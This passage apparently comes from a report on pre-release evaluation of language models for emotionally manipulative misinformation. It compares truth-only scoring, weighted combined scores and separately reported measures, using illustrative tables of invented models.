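But monitoring alone can't show whether the emotion in a post made it spread. The people who run influence campaigns choose which claims to make frightening, so comparing their frightening and calm posts has the same problems as the data from X. OpenAI may also be unable to track a message once someone copies it from ChatGPT to another website. An experiment before release can measure the effect of the wording, and monitoring can show how often people use that wording to deceive.

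### Truth only, a combined score or separate measures

Scoring only truth is the simplest option. Fact-checkers can agree on most claims, and a truth score catches calm falsehoods without penalising true warnings. But Models A and B would get the same score, because their posts contain the same false claims, even though Model B has a much larger effect on sharing.

A combined score would take both truth and emotion into account and give each model a single number, which makes ranking easy. The difficulty is choosing the weights. In this invented example, a higher score is worse:

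| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| False statements | 10% | 30% |
| Frightening messages | 40% | 10% |
| Score with equal weights | 25 | 20 |
| Score with truth weighted at three quarters | 17.5 | 25 |

Model C scores worse when emotion and truth have equal weight, but Model D scores worse when truth counts for more. No experiment can determine the right weights, because they depend on how bad someone thinks a frightening message is compared with a false one. The score also penalises Model C for frightening messages that are true and useful. Counting only messages that are both frightening and false would fix this, but then the invented liver study would count as harmless.

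Reporting several measures separately avoids these problems:

| Measure | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Refusals for each emotion, for true and false claims | Whether asking for emotion makes the model more willing to write falsehoods |
| Accuracy of everything the model adds | Invented culprits, statistics and studies |
| Emotion that readers feel when nobody asked for any | Whether the model makes posts emotional by default |
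| Percentage of readers who share false claims | How far the wording helps falsehoods in total |
| $d$ for anger, fear and joy | Whether each emotion helps falsehoods more than truths |
| Belief in each version | Whether a falsehood convinces people, including a calm one |

The drawback is that the results may conflict, and a company still has to decide whether to release the model. It could set a limit for each measure before testing and require a review if the model exceeds any of them. Setting the limits still takes judgement, but anyone who disagrees with one can see the result and apply a different limit. With a combined score, that judgement is hidden in the weights.

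Separate measures are the best of the three options, mainly because they would distinguish Model A from Model B without punishing true warnings. Scoring the amount of emotion in a text and treating more as worse is the weakest option, since nobody has shown that the amount predicts harm. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that if manipulative behaviour predicted outcomes well, developers could count it as a cheaper substitute for experiments with people. In their study, it did not predict outcomes consistently. The proposed test could check whether such counts predict sharing any better, by comparing an automatic count of fearful language in each post with the number of people who share the post.
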